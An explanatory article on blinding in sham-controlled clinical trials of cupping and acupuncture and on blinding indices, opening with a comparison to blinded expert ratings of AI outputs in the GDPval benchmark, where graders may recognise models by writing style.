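# Blinding when the treatment can be felt: sham-controlled trials and blinded human ratings of AI outputs

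## Blinding, and why a noticeable treatment or a recognisable style weakens it

Blinding means keeping people in a study from knowing which treatment or system they are dealing with. Clinical researchers use it because that knowledge can change the result. A patient who knows she got the new drug may report feeling better for that reason alone. The usual method is to hide the names, for example by having a pharmacist pack the drug and a placebo in identical capsules and keep the list from everyone on the ward. This works for a capsule with no noticeable effects, but less well for cupping, in which a practitioner fixes suction cups to the skin, because the patient feels the pull. Blinding can also be weaker when people compare unlabelled outputs from AI systems, because many readers have learned to recognise how particular systems write.

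Recognisable style may have weakened the blinding in GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as slide decks, spreadsheets and legal or medical documents. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. The authors call these comparisons blinded, but add in a footnote that the experts may still have been able to identify the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. The team had removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone to preserve each model's original output.

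Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and a revised version of the paper keeps the footnote, with the same three cues and the same reason for leaving them in. Scores have risen a great deal since the original comparison, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not say who did the grading or whether they could recognise a model's work. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, contain no GDPval score, though the company still uses the benchmark in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which relates gains on it to growth in business use. Since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from rival companies and are 4.6 points apart,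 it would be useful to know how often graders guessed which model's work they were rating.

### Whom a trial can blind

Clinical researchers have dealt with this for much longer, and in their trials "blinded" means little unless the reader knows who was unaware of which treatment each participant received.

The patient is the most important person to blind for any outcome that patients report themselves. A patient who knows she got the real treatment may improve because she knows it, or may rate the same pain as milder. If she knows she got the dummy, she may drop out or look for treatment elsewhere.

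Practitioners who know which treatment each patient is receiving may encourage one group more or give it extra care. Researchers call the resulting distortion performance bias. Blinding practitioners prevents this, but it is often impossible. Johnson and Goebel (2023) point out in *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* that a surgeon usually has to know which operation she is performing.

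The outcome assessor measures the result, for instance the angle to which a knee bends. If he knows who had the real operation, he may round a borderline reading in its favour, which is detection bias. Johnson and Goebel strongly advise independent, blinded assessors, and a trial can often have them even when the surgeon knows which operation each patient had. Last, the analyst decides which patients to exclude and which statistical model to fit. If she can see which group had the new treatment, she may, without meaning to, make choices that favour it. Labelling the groups "A" and "B" in her data until those choices are final prevents this.

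When the outcome is pain, the patient is also the assessor, because no one else can observe it directly. A trial of cupping for back pain can therefore be biased if the patients know which treatment they had, even if the analyst and everyone else are blinded.

### Hiding the label and preventing the guess

Even if researchers keep the treatment label perfectly secret, a patient may still work out afterwards which treatment she received.

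Johnson and Goebel describe trials that used the simplest dummy device, the same machine disconnected from the power. It looks identical to the working one, but a patient who has read that nerve stimulation tingles, and who feels no tingle, can work out that theirs is the dummy. Patients can also find out by comparing notes in the waiting room or reading the manufacturer's website. In a crossover trial, where each patient has both treatments in turn, they can compare the two directly. Johnson and Goebel therefore pass on recommendations to avoid crossover designs when the dummy produces no sensation, and to exclude patients who have had the real treatment before.

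A better dummy produces some sensation of its own. Sham cups have to do this with suction. In one trial of an implanted stimulator for a back muscle, the real device made the muscle contract and relax for 30 minutes, while the dummy produced a single twitch. The researchers told every patient that they might or might not feel something. Asked later to guess, 59% of the treated patients and 44% of the dummy group named their own group correctly. If everyone had to pick one or the other, 56% of the dummy group thought they had the real device, close to the 59% in the treated group. Johnson and Goebel count the blinding as a success. The two devices felt different, but the blinding worked because patients did not know what the difference meant.

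Scrubbing the filenames in GDPval removed the label identifying each output's source, but graders could still guess the source from the style. The advice to exclude people with previous experience is hard to apply to AI outputs, because the experts best placed to grade a financial model or a legal memo increasingly use these systems at work, and a panel unfamiliar with chatbot prose would now be unusual. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026.

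### The vocabulary, with coffee

Suppose an office manager secretly fills half the cups with decaf, and everyone rates their own alertness at eight o'clock and again at ten.

The decaf is a *sham*, an imitation of the treatment without the ingredient thought to work. It comes in the same cup from the same machine so that people can't tell which drink they were given.

The *placebo response* is all the improvement in the group that got the sham. If the decaf drinkers gain three points of alertness, the placebo response is three points, even though part of that gain would have come anyway as people woke up over the morning. The *placebo effect* is only the part that comes from receiving the cup and believing in it. To measure it, the manager needs some colleagues who drink nothing. If they gain two points, the placebo effect is one point.

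*Belief* is what a person thinks she received, and *expectancy* is how much good she expects it to do. Two colleagues can both be sure they were given real coffee, while one expects to be wide awake by nine and the other, after twenty years of drinking espresso, expects almost no effect.

*Functional unblinding* is the loss of blinding that occurs when a treatment's perceptible effects reveal which treatment someone received. Here, the manager has told nobody which cup they had, but anyone whose hands tremble from the jitters knows.

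Suppose the drinkers of real coffee gain five points and the other group gains three. The two-point difference measures the effect of the caffeine only if both groups got the same lift from believing they had drunk real coffee. If the jitters convinced one group and their absence disappointed the other, the difference also includes an unknown effect of belief.

### How people rate AI outputs

The simplest method is for a *rater*, meaning any person who scores or compares AI outputs, to read one answer and give it a single score, perhaps from one to five, for accuracy or overall quality. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this general kind, in which experts used an established assessment tool to rate ChatGPT's diagnoses and treatment suggestions for forty ear, nose and throat patients. Scores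 are easy to collect, but raters use the scale differently, so one may give a four where another gives a three.

Pairwise comparison avoids that problem. The rater sees two answers to the same request and says which is better, or calls a tie, so her personal scale doesn't affect the result. But seeing the two texts side by side makes differences in style easier to notice.

Researchers summarise pairwise results as a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins. Some also count ties. A system with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses has a win rate of 40%, or 50% with ties included. GDPval's headline figures include ties. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model for each task and had three experts grade each sample, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model over the 220 tasks.

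Those comparisons set a model's output against a human professional's work. The blinding would therefore fail if a grader recognised one of the two files as machine-made, even if the grader couldn't tell Claude from Grok. The graders probably had in mind that a file might come from a machine, because Patwardhan and colleagues report that they told all participants the purpose of the project.

Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time. That leaves many close calls that a hunch about the source could have decided, but it is not evidence that hunches did, since competent people can differ about slide decks for good reasons. Higher agreement would not rule out bias either, because graders who shared a dislike of work that looked machine-made would agree more often.

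GDPval at least disclosed the weakness. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 published human evaluations of language models in healthcare, where one might expect the habit of blinding to be strongest, and found that 56% gave no information on blinding. Readers of those studies cannot tell whether the raters knew they were marking a chatbot. The review's search ended in February 2024, so the figure reflects the period of GPT-4 and its predecessors and is no guide to current practice.

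### From patient to rater

The roles in a trial carry over to AI ratings fairly well.

| In a clinical trial | In a rating study | What can give the source away |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, who feels the treatment and reports the outcome | Rater, who reads the output and judges it | Sensations; style |
| Practitioner, who delivers the treatment | Staff who prompt the system and prepare the files | A remark or a change of manner; a filename |
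| Independent outcome assessor | Checker of one property, such as the totals in a spreadsheet | Contact with the patient; the rest of the document |
| Analyst | Analyst | Group names in the data |

Like the patient with back pain, the rater both experiences what is being tested and measures it. There is an equivalent of the independent assessor only where someone can check part of the quality separately. For example, knowing which system made a spreadsheet doesn't change the totals someone gets by recalculating it. Blinding the analyst may also matter in GDPval, since OpenAI built several of the systems and also computed the win rates.

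One large difference is that the style of an output can be part of its quality, whereas the pull of a suction cup is separate from the pain that the trial measures.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that their experts often considered structure, style, format and aesthetics along with correctness, and that Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead largely because of how its documents and slides looked. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 14% on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint files. Text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that human raters preferred the new model's presentations to those of GPT-5.2 in 68% of comparisons, partly because of their stronger aesthetics. Medical raters also consider more than correctness when they score an answer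 for clarity or empathy, which Tam and colleagues found among the qualities that studies measured.

A fault in a model's output can both lower its quality and reveal which model made it. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated for GDPval had black squares in them. A client would have been right to complain about the squares, and a grader who had seen a few could have recognised the next one at a glance. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt that made the model check its files more carefully. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate against human professionals rose by five percentage points. Better quality presumably explains most of that rise, but the new files also looked less like GPT-5's, and these results can't show how much each change contributed.

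Some other cues are easier to judge. The name Grok in a deliverable only labels the source, and removing it would have hardly affected the quality of the work. Em dashes matter nearly as little, since few clients would mark down a legal memo for them. First-person phrasing is harder to judge, because a reader could fairly like it in a letter to a customer and dislike it in an audit report.

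## How sham cups and sham needles are built, and whether patients can tell

In dry cupping, a practitioner places a cup on the skin and lowers the pressure inside it, either by pumping out some of the air or by heating the air and letting it cool. The skin rises into the cup and stays there for several minutes. Wet cupping adds small cuts, so the suction draws blood. Common theories are that the suction improves circulation and relaxes tight muscles, but nobody has established how it would relieve pain. Cupping often leaves purple marks that last for days.

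Early sham cups were ordinary cups stuck to the skin with adhesive, without suction. *The influence of a series of five dry cupping treatments on pain*, a 2011 pilot trial in neck pain, reports that patients usually recognised the sham even if they had never had cupping before.

### A cup with a hole in it

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Developing and validating a sham cupping device*, solved part of this problem by making a small hole in the cup. The practitioner places the cup and works the pump as usual, and the patient feels the skin lift. Air then leaks in through the hole, and the suction disappears within seconds. Without suction the cup would fall off, so later trials mostly used tape to hold it on for the rest of the session.

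*Cupping therapy for non specific chronic low back pain* (Ernst, 2022) quotes one trial's description of its real and sham cups. The real treatment used four acrylic cups, each 4.5 cm across, on the lower back. Two strokes of a hand pump lowered the pressure inside to 300 millibars below that of the outside air, a drop of about 30%, and the cups stayed on for ten minutes. The sham cups had double-sided tape around the rim and holes less than 2 mm wide, which let the suction out in about three seconds.

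Lee and colleagues tested their sham cup on 34 healthy volunteers, giving 17 real cupping and 17 the sham. They told everyone that the cupping might be real or sham, then asked them to guess which they had received and to rate how strong the sensation was from 0 to 100. The average rating was 48.9 for real cupping and 33.3 for the sham. The team described the sensations as similar and the sham as a credible control.

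That seems a little generous, because the gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the real group would report a stronger sensation than one from the sham group about 70% of the time. But each volunteer had only one kind of cup and nothing to compare it with. The German researchers who used the sham in a trial with patients later wrote that most of the volunteers were unsure which kind they had received.

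### The fibromyalgia trial

That trial was reported in *Efficacy of cupping therapy in patients with the fibromyalgia syndrome* (Lauche, Spitzer and colleagues, 2016). Fibromyalgia causes widespread chronic pain, usually with fatigue and poor sleep. The trial randomly assigned 141 patients, all but two of them women, to real cupping (47), sham cupping (48) or usual care (46). The two cupping groups had five sessions in 18 days. Each session lasted about half an hour, with four to eight cups on the back for 10 to 15 minutes. The sham cups had holes less than 1 mm wide. Elastic tape held the cups on in both groups, so the tape could not reveal which cups were real.

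The researchers also told patients that the trial compared "traditional" cupping with modern "gentle" cupping, without mentioning a sham. They told both groups that any suction they felt would usually fade after a few seconds because the skin's receptors adapt to being stretched. This would give sham patients an innocent explanation when their cups lost suction.

The story worked well at the start. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients in the real group rated their hopes for traditional cupping at 68.1 on average, and patients in the sham group rated theirs for gentle cupping at 64.7. Some patients asked for the gentle kind. Patients consented to the trial without knowing that one of its treatments was a dummy. A university ethics committee had approved the study.

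On day 18, after adjustment for each patient's starting pain, pain in the real cupping group was 12.4 points lower on a 100-point scale than under usual care, but only 3.0 points lower than in the sham group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from sham, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 9.9 points in favour of cupping to 3.9 in favour of the sham. When planning the trial, the team had set 8 points as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient. The trial therefore found no benefit over sham, but it does not quite rule out one large enough to matter.

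#### What the untreated patients add

Average pain fell by 4.4 points with real cupping and by 2.5 with sham, but rose by 8.4 with usual care. Twelve of 47 patients in the real group had a 30% reduction in pain, compared with 9 of 48 in the sham group and only 1 of 46 in the usual-care group. Without the usual-care group, a reader would see small improvements in both cupping groups and might conclude that very little had happened.

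Patients given the sham cup, which lost its suction almost at once, did 9.4 points better than those given usual care (12.4 minus 3.0), about three quarters of cupping's advantage. This improvement reflects non-specific effects, meaning everything a treatment does apart from its supposed active ingredient. Here they could include the patients' hopes, time spent resting, and about two and a half hours of a practitioner's attention.

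The placebo response was only 2.5 points, but the placebo effect looks unexpectedly larger, at nearly 11 points, because the sham patients would presumably have got worse without treatment, as the usual-care patients did.

That estimate may be too high. The usual-care patients knew they were waiting, since the researchers had promised them cupping after day 18, and disappointment may have biased their ratings. Teut, Ullmann and colleagues (2018), in *Pulsatile dry cupping in chronic low back pain*, raise the same worry about their own untreated group. They offered that group eight free sessions afterwards to make the wait easier. A sham cannot remove this bias, because patients in an untreated group know they are not being treated.

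#### What the patients guessed

On day 18 the researchers asked patients whether they had received real or sham cupping. In the real group 32 of 39 answered correctly, as did 30 of 41 in the sham group, far more than expected by chance. None of the patients had experienced cupping before. Lauche and colleagues state that the blinding failed.

The blinding failed only in a limited sense. The 30 sham patients who answered correctly had worked out that they were getting the gentle kind of treatment, but they had no reason to think it was fake. They could be right about their allocation and still expect to get better, which is one way a finding of no difference can hold even when blinding fails.

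Lauche and colleagues argue that the pleasant name preserved the placebo effect, but their data only partly support this. In the sham group, 34 of 40 patients would have recommended the treatment to family or friends, about the same share as in the real group. But sham patients rated its benefit at 39.7 out of 100 on average, against 56.9 for real cupping, even though pain was similar in both groups. The researchers measured expectancy only before the first session, so the near-equal scores can't show what patients expected once they had felt the cups.

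### A trial in which patients could not tell

*Dry cupping therapy is not superior to sham cupping* (Almeida Silva, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) compared dry cupping with the three-second sham cup in 90 people with chronic low back pain. After eight weekly sessions, the two groups' pain at rest differed by 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 10 (confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6).

Jenkins, Verhagen and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of dry cupping compared to placebo cupping*, report that 60% of the sham group believed they had received real cupping, compared with 49% of the group that had. With 45 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the patients did about as well as they would have by guessing at random.

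The two trials used the same basic device, so the gap in guessing needs an explanation.

| | Lauche and colleagues | Almeida Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fibromyalgia, average age 56 | Low back pain, aged 18 to 59 |
| Cups | Four to eight, 5 to 10 cm wide | Four, 4.5 cm wide |
| Hole in the sham cup | Under 1 mm | Under 2 mm |
| Sessions | Five in 18 days | Eight in eight weeks |
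| Possible answers | "Traditional" or "gentle" | Real or placebo |
| Correct in the real group | 82% | 49% |
| Correct in the sham group | 73% | 40% |

The German trial used larger cups, and often more of them, so the real treatment may have been harder to mistake for anything else. People with fibromyalgia also seem to process pain and pressure differently, and may have noticed the suction more. The smaller hole in the German sham probably didn't help patients tell the treatments apart, because air leaks more slowly through a smaller hole, which if anything should have made the sham more convincing.

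The wording of the question seems to matter more. "Gentle" describes how the sham feels. A patient who felt hardly any suction could choose that answer without knowing anything about cupping, and one who had felt strong suction for a quarter of an hour would naturally choose "traditional". In the back-pain trial, patients chose between real and placebo, and a newcomer has little idea how either should feel. The muscle-stimulator trial that Johnson and Goebel described stayed blinded for the same reason. The cover story in the fibromyalgia trial kept patients hopeful, but they may also have learned from it how to interpret what they felt.

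Researchers can choose treatment names that give participants fewer clues. In *Acupuncture for patients with mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 pilot trial, the team told participants that they would receive "classical" or "non-classical" acupuncture, neither of which suggests what the needle will feel like. Researchers could easily test the effect of names in cupping by giving two groups the same sham cup and calling it "gentle" for one and "modern" for the other.

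Patients may also say they had the real treatment because they hope they did. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking* (2026) reports such a pattern in a trial of spinal manipulation, where wrong guesses in the placebo group balanced correct ones in the treated group. Hope could explain why 60% of the sham patients believed their cups were real, but it would not explain why slightly more than half of the patients with real cups, who presumably had the same hopes, thought they had the placebo.

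#### The interviews

Six months after treatment, researchers telephoned some of the patients from the back-pain trial. *Exploring patient experiences of participating in a real and sham dry cupping* (Almeida Silva, Avila and colleagues, 2022) quotes 24 of them, twelve from each group. All 24 had been new to cupping.

Patients in the real and sham groups described the treatment in similar ways. A man in the real group said he no longer felt any pain, and a man in the sham group said he was much better after eight sessions. Each group included someone who had noticed no benefit. Patients in both groups praised the physiotherapists, and several said the sessions relaxed them.

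The two groups described their skin differently. One man in the real group said that his purple marks sometimes scared him. Another had to explain his to his mother, and a third said that people kept asking about them. In the sham group, one woman said the best thing was that her skin "did not turn purple", and another also mentioned the colour of her skin as a benefit. Both women seem to have known that cupping can leave marks, but they apparently thought they were lucky to have none and didn't see this as evidence, the best they had, that their cups were fake.

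Only one of the sham patients brought up the possibility of a placebo. She said she had continued anyway and felt better. None of the twelve is quoted as saying they had worked out which group they were in.

The interviews fit the idea that a cue doesn't reveal the treatment until the patient knows how to interpret it. That idea would also explain why patients with real marks could believe they had the placebo, since a newcomer can't be sure that a placebo cup leaves no marks. But the interviewer asked about the experience in general and did not ask anyone to guess their treatment, and after six months patients may have forgotten a suspicion. *Quantitative evaluation of muscle relaxation efficacy of moving cupping therapy* (2026), which tested cups that slide along the skin, excluded anyone who had tried the treatment before, on the grounds that the rest had nothing to judge by. Inexperience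 can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fibromyalgia patients had never tried cupping either, and 62 of the 80 who answered guessed correctly.

### Marks that other people can see

An assessor can see cupping marks on a patient's back more easily than the patient can, and the 2011 neck-pain pilot described blinding assessors as impracticable for this reason. *The Effect of Traditional Cupping on Pain and Mechanical Thresholds*, a companion trial, had the further problem that wet cupping leaves small wounds.

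The researchers in the fibromyalgia trial blinded the assessors by not telling them which treatment each patient had received. But on day 18, the assessors pressed a probe against muscles of the back and buttocks to find the point at which pressure became painful. Practitioners had placed cups over some of the same muscles during the previous two and a half weeks, so unless the marks had faded, the assessors would have seen them. This matters more for the pressure measurements than for the main result, because patients rated their own pain.

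A shirt would hide cupping marks from an assessor who is handing out questionnaires or watching someone bend. It helps less when the assessment requires bare skin, and it doesn't stop relatives from seeing the marks at home and asking what they are.

### Sham needles, and practitioners who don't know

Acupuncture researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. In one common sham, the Park device, a ring taped to the skin supports a tube, and the practitioner taps a needle down through the tube. The real needle pierces the skin, while the sham needle has a blunt tip and slides back into its handle like a stage dagger, so that it seems to have gone in.

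*Contribution of Vision, Touch, and Hearing to the Use of Sham Devices* describes how people tell real needles from sham ones. Forty healthy volunteers each received sixteen needles in the leg, half of them real, and wore a blindfold for eight. After each needle, they guessed which kind it was and explained why. Touch was the main cue, followed by sight and then hearing. Volunteers took a sharp prick as a sign of a real needle, and a blunt sensation or none at all as a sign of a sham.

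The blindfold made no clear difference. The typical volunteer was right 75% of the time with it and 63% without it, a gap that chance could explain. Blindfolded volunteers mentioned sounds more often when the needle was a sham. When the researchers tried the sham on themselves, they noticed a faint zipping noise as the shaft slid into the handle. These volunteers had an easier task than trial patients do, because the team had shown them both needles beforehand and they could compare one jab with the next.

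In all these designs the practitioner still knows which device she is holding, and may reveal this to the patient. Takakura and Yajima (2007), in *A double-blind placebo needle for acupuncture research*, tried to prevent this by putting both kinds of needle inside an opaque tube, with a stopper that halts the handle at the same point. The sham needle is just long enough to press on the skin, and it passes through extra stuffing at the bottom of the tube so that the practitioner feels something like tissue giving way.

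Ten experienced acupuncturists each inserted 40 of these needles. They identified 170 correctly and 166 incorrectly, and could not decide about the other 64. That is a good result, but all 400 needles went into the hand of one man, Takakura, whose college holds patents on the design. In a clinic, a drop of blood or a wince could reveal whether the needle inside the tube had pierced the skin.

The evidence on patients is weaker. Of 60 volunteers who had one needle of each kind, 80% felt the real one penetrate the skin and 42% had the same sensation with the sham. Nobody wrote down that they had received a sham, but Takakura and Yajima had not told them that shams were in use and did not ask whether they had received one. Takakura and Yajima acknowledge that the test needs repeating with people who know that shams are in use. The protocol in *Efficacy of acupuncture for patients with Parkinson's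 disease–related constipation* (2026) includes a plan to blind the practitioner with another opaque device.

Cupping would be harder to hide from practitioners. An opaque cup could hide whether the skin had risen inside it, but the practitioner would see the marks after removing the cup.

### When the sham may be a treatment

Researchers can also make a sham cup by using weak suction instead of letting the suction out. Teut and colleagues did this in a trial of 110 back-pain patients, using a machine that pulses the suction every two seconds. The real treatment reached 150 to 350 millibars below the outside air. The control, called "minimal cupping", stayed at around 70 millibars, the weakest suction that would keep the cups on the skin. A third group had neither treatment, and all three groups could take paracetamol.

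The weak-suction sham did not blind patients well. After four weeks, 84% of the minimal group identified their allocation correctly, compared with only 55% of the real group. Patients apparently found it easy to recognize weak suction as the sham, but hard to tell whether strong suction was the real treatment.

Pain after four weeks was 21.2 points lower with real cupping than in the group without cups, and 15.7 points lower with minimal cupping. Weak suction came with about three quarters of the benefit, the same share as the holed cup in the fibromyalgia trial, though both trials are small and the match may be a coincidence. The benefit from weak suction could be a placebo effect, or weak suction could produce most of the effect of strong suction.

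Teut and colleagues argue that any control that shortens or weakens the suction may have some specific effect, and that "minimal cupping" would be a better name for it than "sham". Lauche and colleagues concede that this could apply to their own cups, which had holes in them. If they are right, comparing real cupping with a sham underestimates what cupping does. The sham is convincing because patients feel suction, which is the ingredient it is supposed to lack, so removing more suction leaves the control with less effect of its own but makes it less believable. Editing recognisable style out of an AI system's answers involves a similar trade-off wherever the style is part of what makes an answer good.

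The objection to the holed cup depends on three seconds of suction having a substantial effect. In the back-pain trial, the real cups pulled for ten minutes, about 200 times as long, and relieved no more pain. If cupping works by changing the circulation or metabolism of the tissue under the cup, a three-second pull should do very little. The objection is stronger if cupping works through nerves that respond when something deforms the skin, one of the mechanisms Teut and colleagues mention, because a short tug might be enough to activate them. But then there would be little reason to leave the cups on for ten minutes.

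The objection is stronger against minimal cupping, where the suction lasted for the whole session. Real cupping was 5.5 points better than minimal cupping for pain, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points worse to 14.5 better, and somewhat better on a questionnaire about physical health. Some of this difference may be a true effect of stronger suction, and some may reflect the 84% who knew they had the weak version, but the trial can't separate the two.

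### The trials taken together

Jenkins and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of dry cupping against placebo cupping for muscle and joint pain, up to June 2025. They found five, with 281 patients. All five used a placebo cup with a hole in it. Only two, the fibromyalgia trial and the back-pain trial of Almeida Silva and colleagues, checked whether the blinding had worked.

Four of the trials reported pain scores that the reviewers could combine. Shortly after treatment, pain averaged 9.9 points lower on a 100-point scale with real cupping, but the confidence interval ran from 30.5 points lower to 10.7 higher. Jenkins and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low and do not recommend cupping as a treatment on its own. They judged only the back-pain trial to be at low risk of bias, and its estimate slightly favoured the sham.

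*Dry cupping therapy has no effect on pain* (Cavalcanti, de Almeida Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested cupping against a sham in women with knee arthritis and again found no benefit. If the cups went near the joint, these patients could see any marks, so it would be especially useful to check whether they could guess which treatment they got. *Cupping therapy for chronic non-specific low back pain* (Saragiotto, Almeida Silva and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a Cochrane review.

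The average benefit of 9.9 points must come mainly from the two trials that did not check their blinding, because the two that did found little or no difference between real and sham cups. One of the two that did not check, with 37 patients, also had the only clearly favourable result at about four weeks, a difference of 17.2 points. Small trials can produce large effects for many reasons, and these two may have blinded their patients well, but neither reported asking patients which cups they thought they had received, so there is no way to know.

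## Measuring whether blinding held

Researchers usually check blinding by asking patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they had. The simplest version of the question allows two answers, real or sham. Kolahi, Bang and Park's *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) recommends adding "don't know". It also accepts a five-option version, in which patients say whether they "strongly" or "somewhat" believe they had one treatment or the other.

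A question that asks participants to guess their treatment should include every treatment they could have received. In *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave one group of players 20 minutes of weak electric current through the scalp and another group a one-minute sham. A third group wore a cap and rested. Afterwards, all three groups could answer "active", "sham" or "unsure", so players who realised they had only rested had no correct answer to choose.

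Patients who answer "don't know" may have no idea which treatment they received, or may have a strong suspicion and think it more polite to keep quiet. One way to find out is to ask them to guess anyway. Kolahi and his co-authors give the figures from a trial of a cholesterol drug in older people, where 253 of 416 participants first said they didn't know. When pressed, 246 of them guessed, and 124 (almost exactly half) were right, so they apparently hadn't known.

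### Scoring each group

A blinding index turns these answers into a number. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed one that researchers calculate separately for each group:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if everyone in a group guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. If 40% of a group are right, 10% are wrong and the rest don't know, the index is 0.3. A negative value in a sham group means that most of those who guessed thought they had the real treatment.

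In Lauche and colleagues' fibromyalgia trial, the index is (32 − 7) ÷ 39, or 0.64, in the real cupping group and (30 − 11) ÷ 41, or 0.46, in the sham group. In Almeida Silva and colleagues' back-pain trial, the published percentages correspond to 22 correct answers out of 45 with real cups and 18 out of 45 with sham cups, which gives indices of about −0.02 and −0.20.

These four figures assume that every patient guessed one treatment or the other. If some patients said "don't know", blinding in the fibromyalgia trial would look worse, because answers now counted as wrong would stop cancelling out correct ones. If all of those answers were "don't know", the trial's indices would be 0.82 and 0.73. In the back-pain trial, the real group's index could be higher than −0.02, and the sham group's could be further below zero, since 60% of the sham group definitely named the wrong treatment.

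On the same assumption, the trial that used weak suction as its sham has indices of 0.10 for real cupping and 0.68 for minimal cupping.

With groups this small, the indices are imprecise. *Sample size calculations for blinding assessment* (Landsman, Fillery and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the confidence interval. For the fibromyalgia trial, the interval is 0.40 to 0.88 in the real group and 0.19 to 0.73 in the sham group, so chance is a poor explanation for either result. For the back-pain trial, the intervals are −0.31 to 0.27 and −0.49 to 0.09. Those patients may have been guessing at random, but the data are also consistent with a modest ability to recognise the real cups. To estimate an index to within 0.2, a trial may need about 96 people in each group, roughly twice as many as the back-pain trial had.

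Researchers often count blinding as successful if the index lies between −0.2 and 0.2, a rule that Schwartz and Mercaldo (2022) repeat in the manual for their software, *Blinding Assessment Indexes for Randomized, Controlled, Clinical Trials*. In *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials*, Arandjelović (2012) objects that such thresholds are arbitrary and that one person's answer can change whether a trial meets them.

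The cholesterol trial used the five-option question, and whether blinding passed in the drug group depends on how much a "somewhat believe" answer counts. The group's index is 0.16, a pass, if that answer counts as half a guess, but 0.21, a fail, if it counts as a full guess. It makes more sense to report the index with its interval and the raw answers than to report a pass or fail.

### One number for the whole trial

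James, Bloch and colleagues (1996), in *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial*, had earlier devised a single index for all groups together. Their trial tested disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, so a patient could find out what he was taking by having a beer. The index runs from 0 for no blinding to 1 for complete blinding. With the usual weights, which Mercaldo and Schwartz set out in their code for calculating it, the formula simplifies to:

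James index = D + (1 − D) × W ÷ (2 × E)

D is the share of all participants who answered "don't know". W is the share of definite guesses that were wrong, and E is the share that would have been wrong if the guesses were unrelated to the treatment, usually about half. If everyone guesses at random, W equals E and the index is 0.5. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". If the whole confidence interval lies below 0.5, researchers conclude that blinding failed.

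A "don't know" therefore raises the index much more than a random guess does. The cholesterol trial scored 0.74, mainly because 61% of participants said they didn't know. Of the 107 people in the drug group who guessed, 82 were right. The high score is still defensible, because answers to a follow-up question suggested that those who said they didn't know were telling the truth. Few trials ask that question.

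The James index can also fail to show what each group believed. In *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, Martín-Caro Álvarez, Serrano-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) placed needles on either side of a nerve in the forearms of 48 healthy volunteers. Half received current for 20 minutes. The other half felt a few seconds of tingling before the researchers turned the current down to zero. The James index was 0.47 (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.56), and the team concluded that the blinding had worked. But the Bang index was 0.46 in the active group and −0.44 in the sham group.

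If every volunteer had made a definite guess, those values would mean that 73% of the active group and 72% of the sham group thought they had received the active treatment. (The paper incorrectly describes 0.46 as meaning that 46% guessed correctly.) Guesses would be almost unrelated to which group a volunteer was in, which is why the James index came out close to 0.5. It would also have been 0.5 if everyone had guessed by tossing a coin, so it can't distinguish volunteers who had no idea from volunteers who mostly believed they were getting the active treatment.

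The Bang index can also mislead if you look at only one group. Martín-Caro Álvarez and colleagues label the active group "unblinded" because its index was 0.46, but those volunteers may just have been as ready to say "active" as the sham group was. The people who measured the results had nearly the same index for the active group (0.48), but theirs was also 0.46 for the sham group, so they could tell the groups apart.

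| Who guessed | Bang, real treatment | Bang, sham or placebo | James, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibromyalgia patients, cupping | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Back-pain patients, cupping | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| Volunteers, 30 kHz stimulation | 0.46 | −0.44 | 0.47 |
| Assessors, 30 kHz stimulation | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Older people, cholesterol drug | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

If every participant made a guess, half the sum of a trial's two Bang indices is the difference between the groups in the share who thought they had the real treatment. In the fibromyalgia trial, 82% of the real group and 27% of the sham group named traditional cupping, so the difference is 0.55. For the 30 kHz volunteers it is 0.01. This difference is usually the main worry when researchers compare two groups, because a belief that both groups share should raise both results by a similar amount.

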